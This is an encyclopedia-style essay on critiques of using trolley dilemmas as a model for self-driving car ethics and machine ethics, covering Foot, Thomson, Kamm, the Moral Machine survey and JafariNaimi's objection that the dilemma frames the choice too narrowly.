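# Critiques of the trolley problem as a template for machine ethics and self-driving cars

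## What the trolley problem is and how it reached self-driving cars

The trolley problem is the question of why killing one person to save several others seems permissible in some situations and wrong in others where the numbers are the same. Moral philosophers study it through short imagined cases called trolley dilemmas. In the best known, a runaway trolley (a tram) is heading for five people, and the only way to save them is to turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. From about 2015, journalists, psychologists and some philosophers used trolley dilemmas as a model for what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid a crash, and for how machines in general should make moral choices. The claim that they are the right model, called the template claim here, has had critics from the start.

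### Foot's driver and Foot's judge

Dilemmas about runaway trains are older than the philosophical debate about them. In 1905, Frank Chapman Sharp gave Wisconsin undergraduates a questionnaire that included one in which the switchman's own child was on the side track. The modern literature starts with the English philosopher Philippa Foot, who was writing about abortion and needed parallel cases involving adults.

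In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) compared two cases. In the first, a mob will kill five hostages unless a judge produces the culprit for a certain crime. The judge does not know who committed it and can save the hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the second, a tram is running out of control, and all its driver can do is choose which of two tracks it takes. One choice would kill five workmen, and the other would kill a single workman. Both cases exchange one life for five, yet most of us say at once that the driver should steer towards the one man, and are appalled at the thought of the judge framing anybody. Foot noted that we are still appalled if a private individual kills the innocent man and passes him off as the criminal, even though this version involves no corruption of justice.

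A case intuition is an immediate moral judgement about one particular case. Foot's two cases produce intuitions that are hard to reconcile under consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong only because of their outcomes. A consequentialist who grants that the two cases have equally good outcomes must treat the judge and the driver alike. Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that requires maximising total welfare, counting everyone equally. A utilitarian judge would weigh the innocent man, the five hostages and everyone else the execution affects, such as the man's family and the citizens who might stop trusting the courts. Anyone who thinks framing the man is wrong even when it would maximise total welfare needs a deontological distinction, meaning a moral difference that does not depend on outcomes alone.

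Foot mostly weighs two such distinctions against each other in her article. One, which Catholic moralists relied on, is between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it. Their doctrine of double effect holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though it would be wrong to aim at that harm as an end or a means. The tram driver foresees that the man on the track will die but doesn't need him to. Foot remarked that if the man clung to a foothold in the tunnel wall while the tram went by, the driver would not jump off and brain him with a crowbar. The judge does need his man dead, and if the hanging failed, he would have to make sure the man died some other way.

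Foot had once found this conclusive, but she changed her mind because of cases like the following. A hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a certain gas, but this will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient whom nobody can move. Nobody intends his death, and it helps no one, so the doctrine should permit making the gas, as it permits the driver's choice, yet making the gas seems wrong.

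Her own proposal distinguished between negative duties, which are duties not to injure people, and positive duties, which are duties to aid them. Negative duties are generally stricter. The driver has negative duties to both the five and the one. He cannot keep them all, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge and the hospital would injure one person to aid others, and the driver's case doesn't establish whether they may do so. When lives are at stake, the distinction is between killing and letting die. The driver will kill somebody whatever he does, but the judge can refuse to kill, in which case he lets five people die at the hands of the mob.

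Foot said that she had not argued for any general conclusion, and had only tried to show that someone who rejects double effect need not accept "that the size of the evil must always be our guide."

### Thomson's bystander and the footbridge

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson coined the name "the trolley problem" in 1976, according to Lillehammer (2023) in the essay collection *The Trolley Problem*. Her best-known treatment, an article also titled *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson 1985), begins by replacing the judge with a surgeon. Five patients will die today without new organs, and a healthy young man who has come in for a check-up has the right blood type but declines to donate. Everyone Thomson asked said the surgeon may not kill him for his organs. Foot's account fits this answer well, since the surgeon must choose between killing one person and letting five die.

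Thomson then altered the trolley case. The driver has fainted, and a bystander next to the track can throw a switch that turns the trolley onto the one person. If the bystander does nothing, he kills nobody but lets five people die, like the surgeon who refuses to operate. By Foot's reasoning, the bystander should be no freer to act than the surgeon, yet Thomson thought that he may throw the switch. If she was right, the distinction between killing and letting die cannot explain the difference between the two cases.

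Her other famous case, also from 1976, puts you on a footbridge over the track, next to a very fat man who is leaning over the railing. If you gave him a little shove, his body would stop the trolley and the five would live. Everybody she asked said no to this as well, although here too the agent makes the trolley threaten one person instead of five.

Thomson explained the difference between the cases by two features of what the bystander does. He redirects something that already threatens people and will do harm whatever he does, and his means of doing so, turning a trolley onto a track, infringes nobody's rights in itself. The surgeon does not redirect a threat, because organ failure threatens his patients and he does not turn it on the young man. The person on the footbridge does redirect the trolley, but by toppling a man off the bridge, which infringes that man's rights even if he lands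 unhurt. Thomson rejected a simpler explanation, that the surgeon and the person on the footbridge use someone and the bystander does not. On that explanation, the bystander could still save the five if the lone workman vanished, whereas the surgeon could save nobody without the young man. But suppose that the side track curves back towards the five, and that only the lone workman's bulk will stop the trolley before it reaches them. The bystander then needs the workman too, and Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference.

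The table sets out the cases so far against the two distinctions that Foot discussed.

| Case | What the agent does to the five by holding back | Is harming the one the means of saving the five? | Usual case intuition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tram driver | Kills them | No | May steer towards the one |
| Judge | Lets them die | Yes | May not frame him |
| Hospital gas | Lets them die | No | May not make the gas |
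| Surgeon | Lets them die | Yes | May not operate |
| Bystander | Lets them die | No | May throw the switch |
| Footbridge | Lets them die | Yes | May not push |

The hospital and bystander cases have the same entries in both middle columns but opposite verdicts. Foot's two distinctions, even together, therefore cannot explain all six intuitions, and much of the later literature is a search for something that can.

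### Why the problem needs more than one case

Thomson described the problem differently at different times. In 1976 she asked why the driver may turn his trolley when the surgeon may not operate, and in 1985 she asked the same question about a bystander instead of the driver. Frances Kamm, the American philosopher who has probably worked on these cases longest, prefers a wider description. Many people who reject consequentialism believe in a side constraint on harming those who threaten nobody. This constraint takes priority over the greater good, so we may produce the greater good only in ways that respect it. In *Who Turned the Trolley?*, Kamm (2013) describes the problem as how to say exactly what this constraint forbids, given that it apparently lets someone turn a trolley onto an innocent person. The same problem arises when someone could divert a missile from a large city to a country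 town.

Kamm also found a gap in Foot's answer, opposite to the one Thomson found. In her case, the driver will kill five people unless he presses a button that topples a fat man from a bridge into the trolley's path. Foot's principle appears to allow this, since he would kill one person rather than five, but Kamm thinks it plainly wrong. So even a person who is about to kill many is not permitted to use just any means to kill fewer.

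On each of these descriptions, the trolley problem arises from a comparison, so stating it takes more than one dilemma. In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2022) applies it to cars by asking how we could justify claiming that a self-driving car should not swerve if we accept that someone should divert the trolley in an apparently similar case. The need for comparison also explains why the cases look so contrived. Kamm likens them to scientific experiments, built so that one theory permits what another forbids and our intuitions can help us choose between the two.

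Intuitions about these cases can change, even among the people who devised them. In 2008 Thomson reversed her view and argued that the bystander may not throw the switch. She imagined a bystander who could also turn the trolley onto himself. In her view, he may not sacrifice the workman to save the five when he could sacrifice himself instead. Morality does not require him to give up his life, though, so he may let the five die. Thomson argued that if he would not sacrifice himself when he could, he may not sacrifice someone else when he lacks that option. Kamm still holds that the bystander may turn the trolley.

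Outside this literature, "the trolley problem" usually means any one of the dilemmas, or something looser. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a review of the technology's difficulties, applies the phrase to any extreme traffic event in which a collision is probably unavoidable. The event that matters here has a plainer name, a crash dilemma, in which a self-driving car cannot avoid all harm and its software affects who is harmed.

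### Machine ethics and the self-driving car

Machine ethics tries to build moral decision-making into machines. Its researchers have drawn on the main traditions of moral philosophy. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) cites earlier systems based on deontology (the ethics of duties and constraints), consequentialism, and virtue ethics (which starts from the character of a good person). The paper illustrates the need for such work with a car that detects pedestrians at an intersection too late to brake, and calls this an instance of the trolley problem.

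In outline, the software in such a car runs through a cycle many times a second. Cameras, radar and often lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw data. A perception stage turns the data into a list of objects with estimated positions and speeds, each with some uncertainty, such as what is probably a cyclist about thirty metres ahead. A prediction stage estimates where each object may go over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. A planning stage then compares paths the car could take, scores them for such things as collision risk, traffic rules, progress and comfort, and picks the best. The car steers and brakes accordingly, and the process repeats, as *Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars* (2018) notes in its own summary. Some newer systems train one large neural network to do most of this in a single step. Brookings'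 *The folly of trolleys* describes the decision-making using a mathematical model called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP the system cannot observe the true state of the road with certainty. It keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these as data arrive, and chooses actions for the highest expected total of a numerical reward that its designers have defined. Designers could in principle add a selection rule, which would determine which people the software puts at risk when the car cannot avoid harm.

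### From trams to cars

Kamm came close to comparing the trolley problem with self-driving cars two decades before the comparison became popular. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) recounts that her 1996 book *Morality, Mortality* includes a self-driving ambulance. Someone must program it in advance either always to put speed first when it carries dying patients, even if that means crashing into pedestrians, or never to do so. No such vehicle was on the road at the time, and Kamm was asking, as a question in moral theory, whether anyone could justify the first program.

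Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen brought the trolley problem into machine ethics in *Moral Machines* (2009). Using the example of a driverless train, they asked whether trolley cases might be among "the first frontiers for artificial morality", since driverless systems would have to make split-second decisions with lives at stake. In 2015 Patrick Lin, a philosopher who wrote one of the earliest papers on the ethics of self-driving cars, applied the problem to them and suggested that the famous thought experiment might now happen in the real world. *Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy* (2019) uses one of Lin's dilemmas to ask students how they would program the car, and treats the trolley problem as an abstraction of many dilemmas involving AI.

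*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) lists three substitutions that adapt the trolley problem to self-driving cars. A self-driving car replaces the trolley, its pre-programmed software replaces the bystander, and a road with some barrier along it replaces the track. In one typical version, a child runs in front of a car that is approaching a tunnel. The software calculates that braking alone will not be enough, but the car can swerve as it brakes. Other versions add an option, absent from the classic cases, that kills or injures the car's own passenger.

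The press began applying the trolley problem to self-driving cars in 2015, when, by Nyholm's account, the cars had been in about twenty minor crashes and nobody had been seriously hurt. A *Washington Post* headline that year read "Driverless Cars Are Colliding with the Creepy Trolley Problem". Much of the coverage followed the work of Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, psychologists and behavioural economists who saw a striking resemblance between unavoidable crashes and trolley dilemmas. They later collected the public's answers to millions of these dilemmas in an online survey, the Moral Machine. Nyholm interprets the headlines as a hype cycle. By 2016 the *Washington Post* was reporting that Google's head of self-driving cars played down the trolley problem, and in 2019 *Robotics Business Review* reported experts' arguments that trolley dilemmas should not influence policy at all.

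## The argument for using trolley dilemmas as a template

At its strongest, the case for the template claim has five premises:

1. Self-driving cars will meet crashes in which every available option harms someone.
2. In some of these crashes, the car's software can predict and control who is harmed.
3. Someone must therefore settle the choice in advance, by writing a selection rule.
4. What matters for that rule is who, and how many people, each option would hit.
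5. Judgements about stylised cases that vary these features are good evidence of what the rule should be.

If all five are true, designers looking for a selection rule should study judgements about trolley dilemmas. Extending the claim to machines in general also requires assuming that their hard choices resemble crashes in these respects.

The first premise could be true even if the cars drive well. In a chapter of *Autonomes Fahren*, a German volume on automated driving, Patrick Lin argues that physics alone may make an accident unavoidable. Other possible causes he lists include misaligned sensors, bad weather, malicious people and bad luck. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) accept that the dilemmas they describe look unlikely, but point out that even unlikely events will happen once millions of these cars are on the road.

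*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) discusses an example that illustrates the kind of control the second premise requires. A self-driving car is crossing a two-lane bridge when a bus in the other lane swerves into its path. The car will hit the bus if it brakes and the side of the bridge if it swerves. Planning software already scores paths for collision risk, so it has at least a rough estimate of what the car would hit on each path. Critics doubt that a car in this situation would still have enough control to carry out a choice, but the premise requires such control only in some cases.

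A human driver on that bridge would react in an instant, and nobody would expect her to have a policy. A self-driving car's response depends on what its makers did months or years earlier. Leaving out a rule doesn't spare them the choice, because a car that simply brakes in its lane also endangers some people and spares others, and its makers could have foreseen that. Bonnefon and colleagues go further and claim that cars would need rules for these situations even if the situations never arose. That is hard to accept, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim, made in *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), that people should agree on a solution beforehand however rare the cases are.

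Lin's *Ethics and Autonomous Cars* argues that any design trading a collision with one object for a collision with another involves a value judgement. The fourth premise specifies what that judgement is about, and defenders can read its "who" broadly, to cover whether someone is a passenger or a pedestrian, a child or an adult, crossing legally or against the light. The premise therefore doesn't commit them to considering only how many people are harmed, but it leaves out most of what led up to the crash.

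The last premise relies on moral philosophers' method of varying one feature at a time in contrived cases. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues concede that a real accident offers more than two options and involves many factors missing from their cases. They reply that realistic crashes would make it difficult to separate the effects of different factors. Mind Matters (2020) quotes this reply in order to attack it. Some researchers have moved directly from such judgements to engineering advice. For example, *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) presents the results of a virtual driving study as guidelines for automated vehicles.

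### Cars people approve of and cars they would buy

Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys with 1,928 participants in total and published the results in *Science* in 2016. They recruited US residents between June and November 2015 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid each participant 25 cents. The paper acknowledges that people recruited this way do not necessarily represent the US population.

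In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When asked for the most moral way to program such cars, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), they gave a median answer of 85. In the second survey, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved. Participants in the third survey still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the scale when they imagined a family member in the car with them.

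The same people did not want to own such a car. When asked how likely they were to buy one that would sacrifice them and their relative to minimise casualties, they gave a median answer of 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if it killed ten or twenty pedestrians. In another survey, participants had 100 points to divide among different algorithms. They gave an algorithm that killed its own passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 when asked what they would buy themselves.

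Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which each person is tempted to free-ride on a policy that would be best for everyone if all followed it. The usual remedy is regulation, so they asked about it in their last two surveys. On average, participants did not agree that the law should enforce the sacrifice, even where it would save ten lives. Their median likelihood of buying a car was 59 if the government left its algorithm alone and 21 if the government required it to minimise casualties. If people acted on these answers, such a law could cause more deaths by delaying a safer technology than it prevented in rare dilemmas. The researchers warned that these attitudes concerned a very new issue and might not last.

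These results complicate the premise that judgements about stylised cases are good evidence for a selection rule. Participants answered differently when asked what is moral than when asked what they would buy or want the law to require. Anyone who hopes to derive such a rule from public judgement must first decide which of these questions to ask.

### The Moral Machine

Ordinary surveys can test one or two preferences at a time, such as whether people would rather spare many lives than few. Combining a dozen such preferences produces millions of scenarios, and testing them would take far more respondents than an ordinary survey can recruit. Awad and colleagues, including Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, therefore built a website that people might enjoy and share. They launched it in June 2016, and their 2018 article in *Nature* reported 39.61 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries,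 dependencies and territories.

Visitors judged thirteen dilemmas per session. In one published example, the visitor sees the question "What should the self-driving car do?" and two pictures. In both, a self-driving car's brakes have failed as it approaches a crossing. On the left, the car stays on course and kills two elderly men and an elderly woman, who are crossing against the signal. On the right, it swerves and kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. A skull marks each person who dies, and a button opens a written description. The visitor clicks on the preferred outcome, and the next dilemma appears after a short animation.

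Each passenger in this example has an older counterpart of the same sex on the crossing, so the groups match in number and sex but differ in age. However, one group is also inside the car, while the other is on the road, crossing illegally, and will die if the car does not swerve. A single click can't show which of these differences influenced the visitor, so the website generated the dilemmas partly at random, as Awad and colleagues explain in their supplementary material. In each session of thirteen dilemmas, two tested each of six characteristics of the people or animals at risk, and one was entirely random. For every dilemma, the software also varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was in the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. With twenty characters to draw on, this gave about 26 million possible dilemmas, not counting the entirely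 random ones.

The table gives the nine factors, from the strongest overall preference to the weakest.

| Factor | What the dilemmas contrasted | Whom or what respondents favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans and pets | Humans |
| Number | A group and the same group with one to four more members | The larger group |
| Age | Younger and older people | The younger |
| Law | Pedestrians crossing legally and illegally | Those crossing legally |
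| Social status | Executives and homeless people | Executives |
| Fitness | Fitter and less fit people | The fitter |
| Gender | Women or girls and men or boys | Women and girls |
| Relation to the car | Pedestrians and passengers | Pedestrians |
| Intervention | Staying on course and swerving | Staying on course |

To compare the factors, the researchers calculated an average marginal component effect for each. For age, this is the probability that respondents spare the younger group minus the probability that they spare the older group, averaged over all the other features of the dilemmas. Respondents had to spare one group or the other, so the result of 0.49 means they spared the younger group about three times out of four. The four characters they spared most often were the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman.

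The effect for staying on course was only 0.06, so respondents were almost indifferent between killing people by swerving and killing them by going straight. Foot's account would predict something similar if the car is like her tram driver, who kills somebody whichever way he steers. The result would be more surprising if the car is like Thomson's bystander. The website also had a separate section with three classic trolley dilemmas, including the footbridge, but the *Nature* article does not discuss the answers.

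Nearly half a million respondents also completed a questionnaire about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. When the researchers split them into two groups by any one of these characteristics, both groups favoured the same side on all nine factors. For instance, men and women both preferred to spare female characters, though women did so more strongly.

Differences between countries were larger. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, Awad and colleagues found three clusters with similar preferences, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The Western cluster contained North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster combined Latin America with France and some territories under French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker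 in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere and strongest in the Southern one. Respondents in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and especially strong preferences for sparing women and fit people. Respondents from countries with a stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally, and those from more economically unequal countries gave more weight to social status.

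The researchers acknowledged two limits of the data. Their respondents were self-selected and probably more tech-savvy than the general public, so policymakers should not treat the results as the final word on what societies prefer. The dilemmas also assumed that the car recognised every character correctly and that every outcome was certain. The researchers called these assumptions technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable.

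### Why ask the public?

Awad and colleagues justify their research mainly by the need for public acceptance. Bonnefon and colleagues cite an estimate that self-driving cars could eliminate up to 90% of traffic accidents, but that gain depends on people buying the cars and tolerating them on the road. People may do neither if the cars follow rules that offend them. On this argument, even if ethicists agreed on how a car should resolve a dilemma, their work would be useless if citizens rejected the answer and kept driving themselves. For example, policymakers who decide not to give children special protection will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash when a car first sacrifices a child.

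This reasoning supports finding out what the public thinks, but the template claim requires a stronger conclusion. Awad and colleagues themselves say that public preferences need not be the main arbiter of policy. A manufacturer could learn from a survey which rules will cause outrage without getting any evidence about which rules are right.

The purchase figures from the earlier surveys also count against part of the argument. Participants thought cars that minimise casualties were the most moral, but they were least willing to buy them. A manufacturer that followed public morality could therefore lose the safety gain, as could one that ignored it. If the goal is acceptance, what people would buy and tolerate matters at least as much as what they think a car should do.

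Some of the same researchers went beyond describing preferences. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Awad said that the Moral Machine's original purpose was purely descriptive. But he, Dsouza and Rahwan also co-wrote *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which proposed automating ethical decisions by vote and used about 18 million of the website's comparisons, from 1.3 million people. The proposal treats respondents as voters whose preferences an algorithm can combine into a decision. This gives their answers an authority that the argument from acceptance does not give them.

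### Four uses of the template

Writers on machine ethics use trolley dilemmas in at least four ways. Each relies on different premises, so an objection can defeat one use without defeating the others.

The most literal use treats the dilemma as a situation to program for: a car will one day face something like it, so its makers need to write a rule for choosing what the car does. Keeling discusses several algorithms that take a trolley dilemma as input and return the permissible actions. One, by the philosopher Derek Leben, compares everyone's chances of survival under each option and picks the option that gives the worst-placed person the best chance. This use needs all five premises. Keeling defends trolley dilemmas against several critics, but he thinks this use fails because a car will often not know how many people are involved, let alone their chances of survival, and because engineers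 do not generally build driving software to follow explicit rules of this kind. Even so, Hölzer, of Hamburg University of Technology, observes that the current literature concentrates on crashes in which a car must distribute unavoidable harm.

Trolley dilemmas can be used as a survey instrument, as in the Moral Machine, to measure which features of a crash affect people's judgements. The answers can be informative even if nobody believes that a car will ever choose between three pensioners and a family, just as psychologists can learn from people's responses to fictional stories. But the answers must reflect attitudes that people would also have towards real cars, and critics should question whether they do.

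Philosophers more often use the dilemma as an idealisation, a deliberate simplification that isolates one factor for study. Keeling compares it to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whose particles take up no space and collide without losing energy. No such gas exists, but the law still describes the behaviour of many real gases. In Keeling's driving example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car could accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but saving the crowd, or it could brake and let the crowd die. If minimising harm were all that mattered, the car would have to hit him. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake, and infers that it matters whether a car does harm or merely allows it. Designers can take this distinction into account in ordinary planning even if the motorcyclist case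 never occurs.

Keeling also uses decision theory to explain how a case without uncertainty can bear on driving, which is full of it. On the standard account, a car that is unsure which of several states of the world is actual should choose the action with the highest value of

Σ cr(ωᵢ) · u(xᵢ),

where cr(ωᵢ) is the probability it assigns to state ωᵢ, and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of what the action would bring about in that state. Trolley dilemmas contribute nothing to the probabilities. They help to settle u, for instance by showing whether a death that the car causes counts for more than one it allows, and that question arises whether or not the outcome is certain. The defence works only if what matters in simple cases still matters in complicated ones. The comparison with gases is weaker here, since physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the law, and nobody has an equivalent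 measurement for moral principles.

Finally, researchers use trolley dilemmas to test a machine's morality, often with no car involved. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) measures how far language models' choices on the nine factors differ from those of human respondents. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) adapts three of the factors to non-fatal dilemmas for robots and takes country scores from the original survey. Proof that cars never face crash dilemmas would not undermine these tests, but they assume that agreement with the average respondent is a mark of good moral judgement.

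## JafariNaimi's objection that the dilemma frames the choice too narrowly

All five premises of the argument for the template claim concern the moment when a crash is unavoidable, or a rule for that moment. Nassim JafariNaimi, a scholar of design and digital media who now uses the name Nassim Parvin, thinks anyone who starts there has already left out most of what matters. Her article *Our Bodies in the Trolley's Path* (2017) is subtitled "Why Self-driving Cars Must *Not* Be Programmed to Kill". The subtitle looks like a retort to *Why Self-Driving Cars Must Be Programmed to Kill* (2015), an *MIT Technology Review* article claiming that carmakers had to solve an impossible ethical dilemma before their cars could become widespread.

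JafariNaimi objects to the trade-off that proponents of self-driving cars accept, as well as to the thought experiment. Proponents stress that the cars will reduce accidents. They admit that some fatal accidents will remain, in which "moral algorithms" will determine who lives, but they consider the benefits worth it. JafariNaimi replies that enthusiasm for the technology has made it hard to see what people would be agreeing to, and that the choice between these deaths and today's is a false one.

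### From a solved dilemma to a rule for cars

Nyholm quotes a passage in which JafariNaimi sums up her case. She writes that ethical situations are deeply uncertain and have "an organic character", that our own place in them matters greatly, and that our actions have broad, long-ranging effects beyond the immediate outcome. She concludes that a principle that appears to solve an experimental dilemma "may or may not serve similar ethical situations encountered in real life."

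That conclusion is much more cautious than her subtitle. If it is correct, a principle drawn from a dilemma might still work well on the road, but success in the dilemma is not enough to show this, so a defender of the template claim needs a further argument.

Keeling can more easily answer the point about factual uncertainty, because his appeal to expected value already allows for it, however hard the probabilities are to estimate. The word "organic" raises a harder problem for him, because it suggests that the features of a situation get their moral importance partly from one another and so can't be weighed separately and added up.

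Suppose that survey respondents spare the younger group nine times out of ten when everyone is crossing legally, but only five times out of ten when the younger group has run out against the light. If both situations are equally common in the survey, the average is seven out of ten, which doesn't describe either situation. The Moral Machine's headline figures are averages of this kind. Researchers can look for such interactions among the features they included, but not with features they left out, such as that these children run across here every day because the nearest crossing is half a mile away.

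In Georgia Tech's *Ethics in Tech*, Parvin says that ethical situations are ambiguous by nature, whereas moral algorithms depend on certainty and clear rules. Her description of the algorithms is not quite right, because much of the software no longer follows rules that anyone wrote. But Stilgoe, in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, gives a reason to think that learned rules make Parvin's worry worse. If a neural network ends up favouring some people over others in a crash, its makers may be unable to explain why, and Stilgoe fears that companies could use this as a convenient way to avoid liability.

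Her claim about our place in the situation is partly about who is judging. A visitor to the Moral Machine judges two groups without belonging to either. People approved of different cars from the ones they would buy, which already suggested that their position affects their judgment. JafariNaimi's title puts "our bodies" in the trolley's path, where most people in a city full of these cars would be, and Parvin asks what it would be like to live where "at any moment, you can be the target of a killing algorithm."

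A defender can answer that rules for public roads ought to be impartial, so judging from outside is an advantage. That seems fair when weighing passengers against pedestrians. But even an impartial judge has to know whose decision she is judging, because what a bystander may do in an emergency doesn't settle what a company may plan years ahead and sell, or what a state may require of everyone.

A selection rule would have long-range effects because it would run in every car of a given model and people would learn to adapt to it, whereas a bystander throws a switch once. Parvin gives an example from the early twentieth century. When cars injured children, she says, courts ruled overwhelmingly for owners and drivers and blamed the mothers' negligence, and one can draw a straight line from those rulings to streets where children can no longer play. That surely overstates the connection, because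 faster and denser traffic would have endangered children under almost any law. But if parents had to keep children and cars apart, drivers and planners had less reason to do so, and nobody would have noticed that effect by judging one collision at a time.

The objection counts against deriving a policy from a dilemma that leaves out what happens after the crash. It doesn't refute consequentialism, which can consider distant effects as well as near ones.

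### The street around the crossing

JafariNaimi wants to replace the bargain with what she calls a genuine caring concern for the lives lost in car accidents, now and in the future, which would recognise "the systemic biases and power structures that make certain groups more vulnerable than others." Trolley dilemmas leave out why people are on the track. On a real street, someone may be in the road because she can't afford a car, is too young to drive, or lives where nobody built a pavement. These facts explain why some people meet traffic unprotected so much more often than others, and a rule that starts from who is in front of the car takes that pattern for granted.

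Bias can also enter when software sorts the people it detects. A selection rule based on age or status needs categories, such as the Moral Machine's executives and homeless people. Even if the categories were better, the software would have to apply them accurately. Stilgoe recalls that Google's image-recognition algorithms misidentified black people as gorillas and that the company's engineers could not locate the fault. This example comes from outside driving and shows only that such errors happen, but a car with a similar fault would treat people unfairly even if its rule were fair.

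The dilemma also leaves out the question of who gains from the technology, which Stilgoe's history helps to answer. From the 1950s to the end of the century, planners assumed that self-driving cars would have to communicate with equally intelligent highways. Machine learning needs tightly defined tasks, and its use in cars encouraged engineers to isolate a "driving task", cut it into sub-tasks and present it as solvable. Once people accept that definition, a company selling cars can offer to solve the problem, while a city's wish for fewer cars seems irrelevant. Stilgoe observes that arguments about risk tend to turn into arguments about what a technology is for and what the alternatives are, but someone answering a trolley dilemma cannot raise those questions.

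In May 2016 Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla, in its "Autopilot" mode, failed to detect a white truck crossing his path and hit the trailer at 74 miles per hour. The questions worth asking about his death concerned the sensors, the name "Autopilot" and Tesla's description of the system as being in a "public beta phase". A rule for choosing who dies would not have answered them, because the car did not select him over anybody else.

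What would a caring concern change in practice? Parvin suggests investing in public transport and turning parking lots and driving lanes into pavements, bike lanes and green space. Take the child who runs into the road. Someone using the template asks whom the car should hit. Someone following Parvin asks why cars pass that spot so fast, and whether the parked ones hide the child. Such changes can have large effects, because braking distance grows with the square of speed:

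d = v² / 2a,

where v is the speed and a the deceleration. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only about 5 from 30 km/h, leaving aside any delay before the brakes act. At the lower speed, a child 10 metres away is no longer part of a crash dilemma.

The proposal would be slow to carry out, because city governments take years to redesign streets, and carmakers have to ship software in the meantime. Concern for everyone is also not enough to decide how to divide a budget between a bus line in one district and safer crossings in another. To make that decision, planners would have to compare harms to different people, which is part of what JafariNaimi dislikes about the dilemmas, although the planners would have more than two options.

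### Why were there too few lifeboats?

Allen Wood, a Kant scholar, had made a similar complaint about trolley dilemmas in 2011, before anyone applied it to cars. According to Nyholm, Wood drew on a lecture by the novelist Dorothy Allison about a case in which the only lifeboat can go either to five people or to one. Allison found it immoral to think about the problem in this way, and said that the only proper question was why nobody had provided more lifeboats. Wood thought her response "far more sensible and right-minded" than most of what philosophers say about such examples. In his view, it is often indeterminate what the agent in a trolley case should do, and the one real moral issue is how anyone allowed the situation to arise.

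Stanford University's *Here's a dilemma Dorothy Allison wants you to think about* (2001) reports the lecture differently. In 1968, when Allison was a first-year student in Florida, a professor told a class of about 170 to imagine twenty people, including a doctor, a preacher and a nursing mother, in a lifeboat that could safely hold twelve. The students had to calculate who would go overboard. Some made lists, while Allison hid in the bathroom. Three decades later, she said she would walk back in and refuse to give up anybody, even if some people had to hang over the side and others had to paddle.

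Wood's objection about missing lifeboats concerns an earlier decision, whereas Allison, in the Stanford report, considers the choice in the boat itself and denies that the professor has listed all the options. She wanted her audience to work out what saving everyone would require and then share the burden. She accepted that some might lose their grip and float away, "but you will not have thrown them over", which is close to Foot's distinction between killing and letting die. She wondered whether the lifeboat was an accurate picture of a society that decides who gets a scholarship and who stays at home to mind the babies, but she did not dismiss it as unrealistic. Allison (2001) expresses a similar idea in the first of her lectures, in *Mean Stories and Stubborn Girls*, where she describes a just society as one in which people don't have to fight for a small advantage over their neighbours.

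Sharing the burden works well on roads. If every driver in a city accepts a slower journey, nobody has to be hit by a car that was going too fast to avoid them. This approach is less useful in the last half-second of a skid, when it is too late for others to take on part of the burden.

Wood's question is useful to an inquiry after the accident, and more useful to a shipping company before it, but it doesn't help the person steering the lifeboat. Wood could reply that she does nothing wrong whichever way she steers, which is roughly what "indeterminate" implies. That may be right for a single human emergency, though Kahn (2024), in *Kantian Trolleyology*, raises difficulties for Wood's treatment of the problem and five other Kantian treatments. A carmaker, however, chooses once for thousands of cars. Even if each collision is indeterminate, the carmaker's choice produces a pattern of deaths,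 and people can reasonably ask why the deaths fall where they do. This is much less of a problem for Wood's weaker remark that there is "nearly always something wrong" with seeing a choice only as one death against five.

### What a car does without a selection rule

Better streets would make crash dilemmas rarer, but they wouldn't settle what a car should do in one. As long as heavy vehicles share space with people, some car will eventually be unable to stop. Suppose its makers agreed with JafariNaimi and gave it no rule for choosing whom to harm. The obvious default, braking hard in lane, would still distribute harm. It protects people on the pavement and in the next lane, and puts the risk mainly on whoever is directly ahead, but also on people in the car and in any vehicle close behind.

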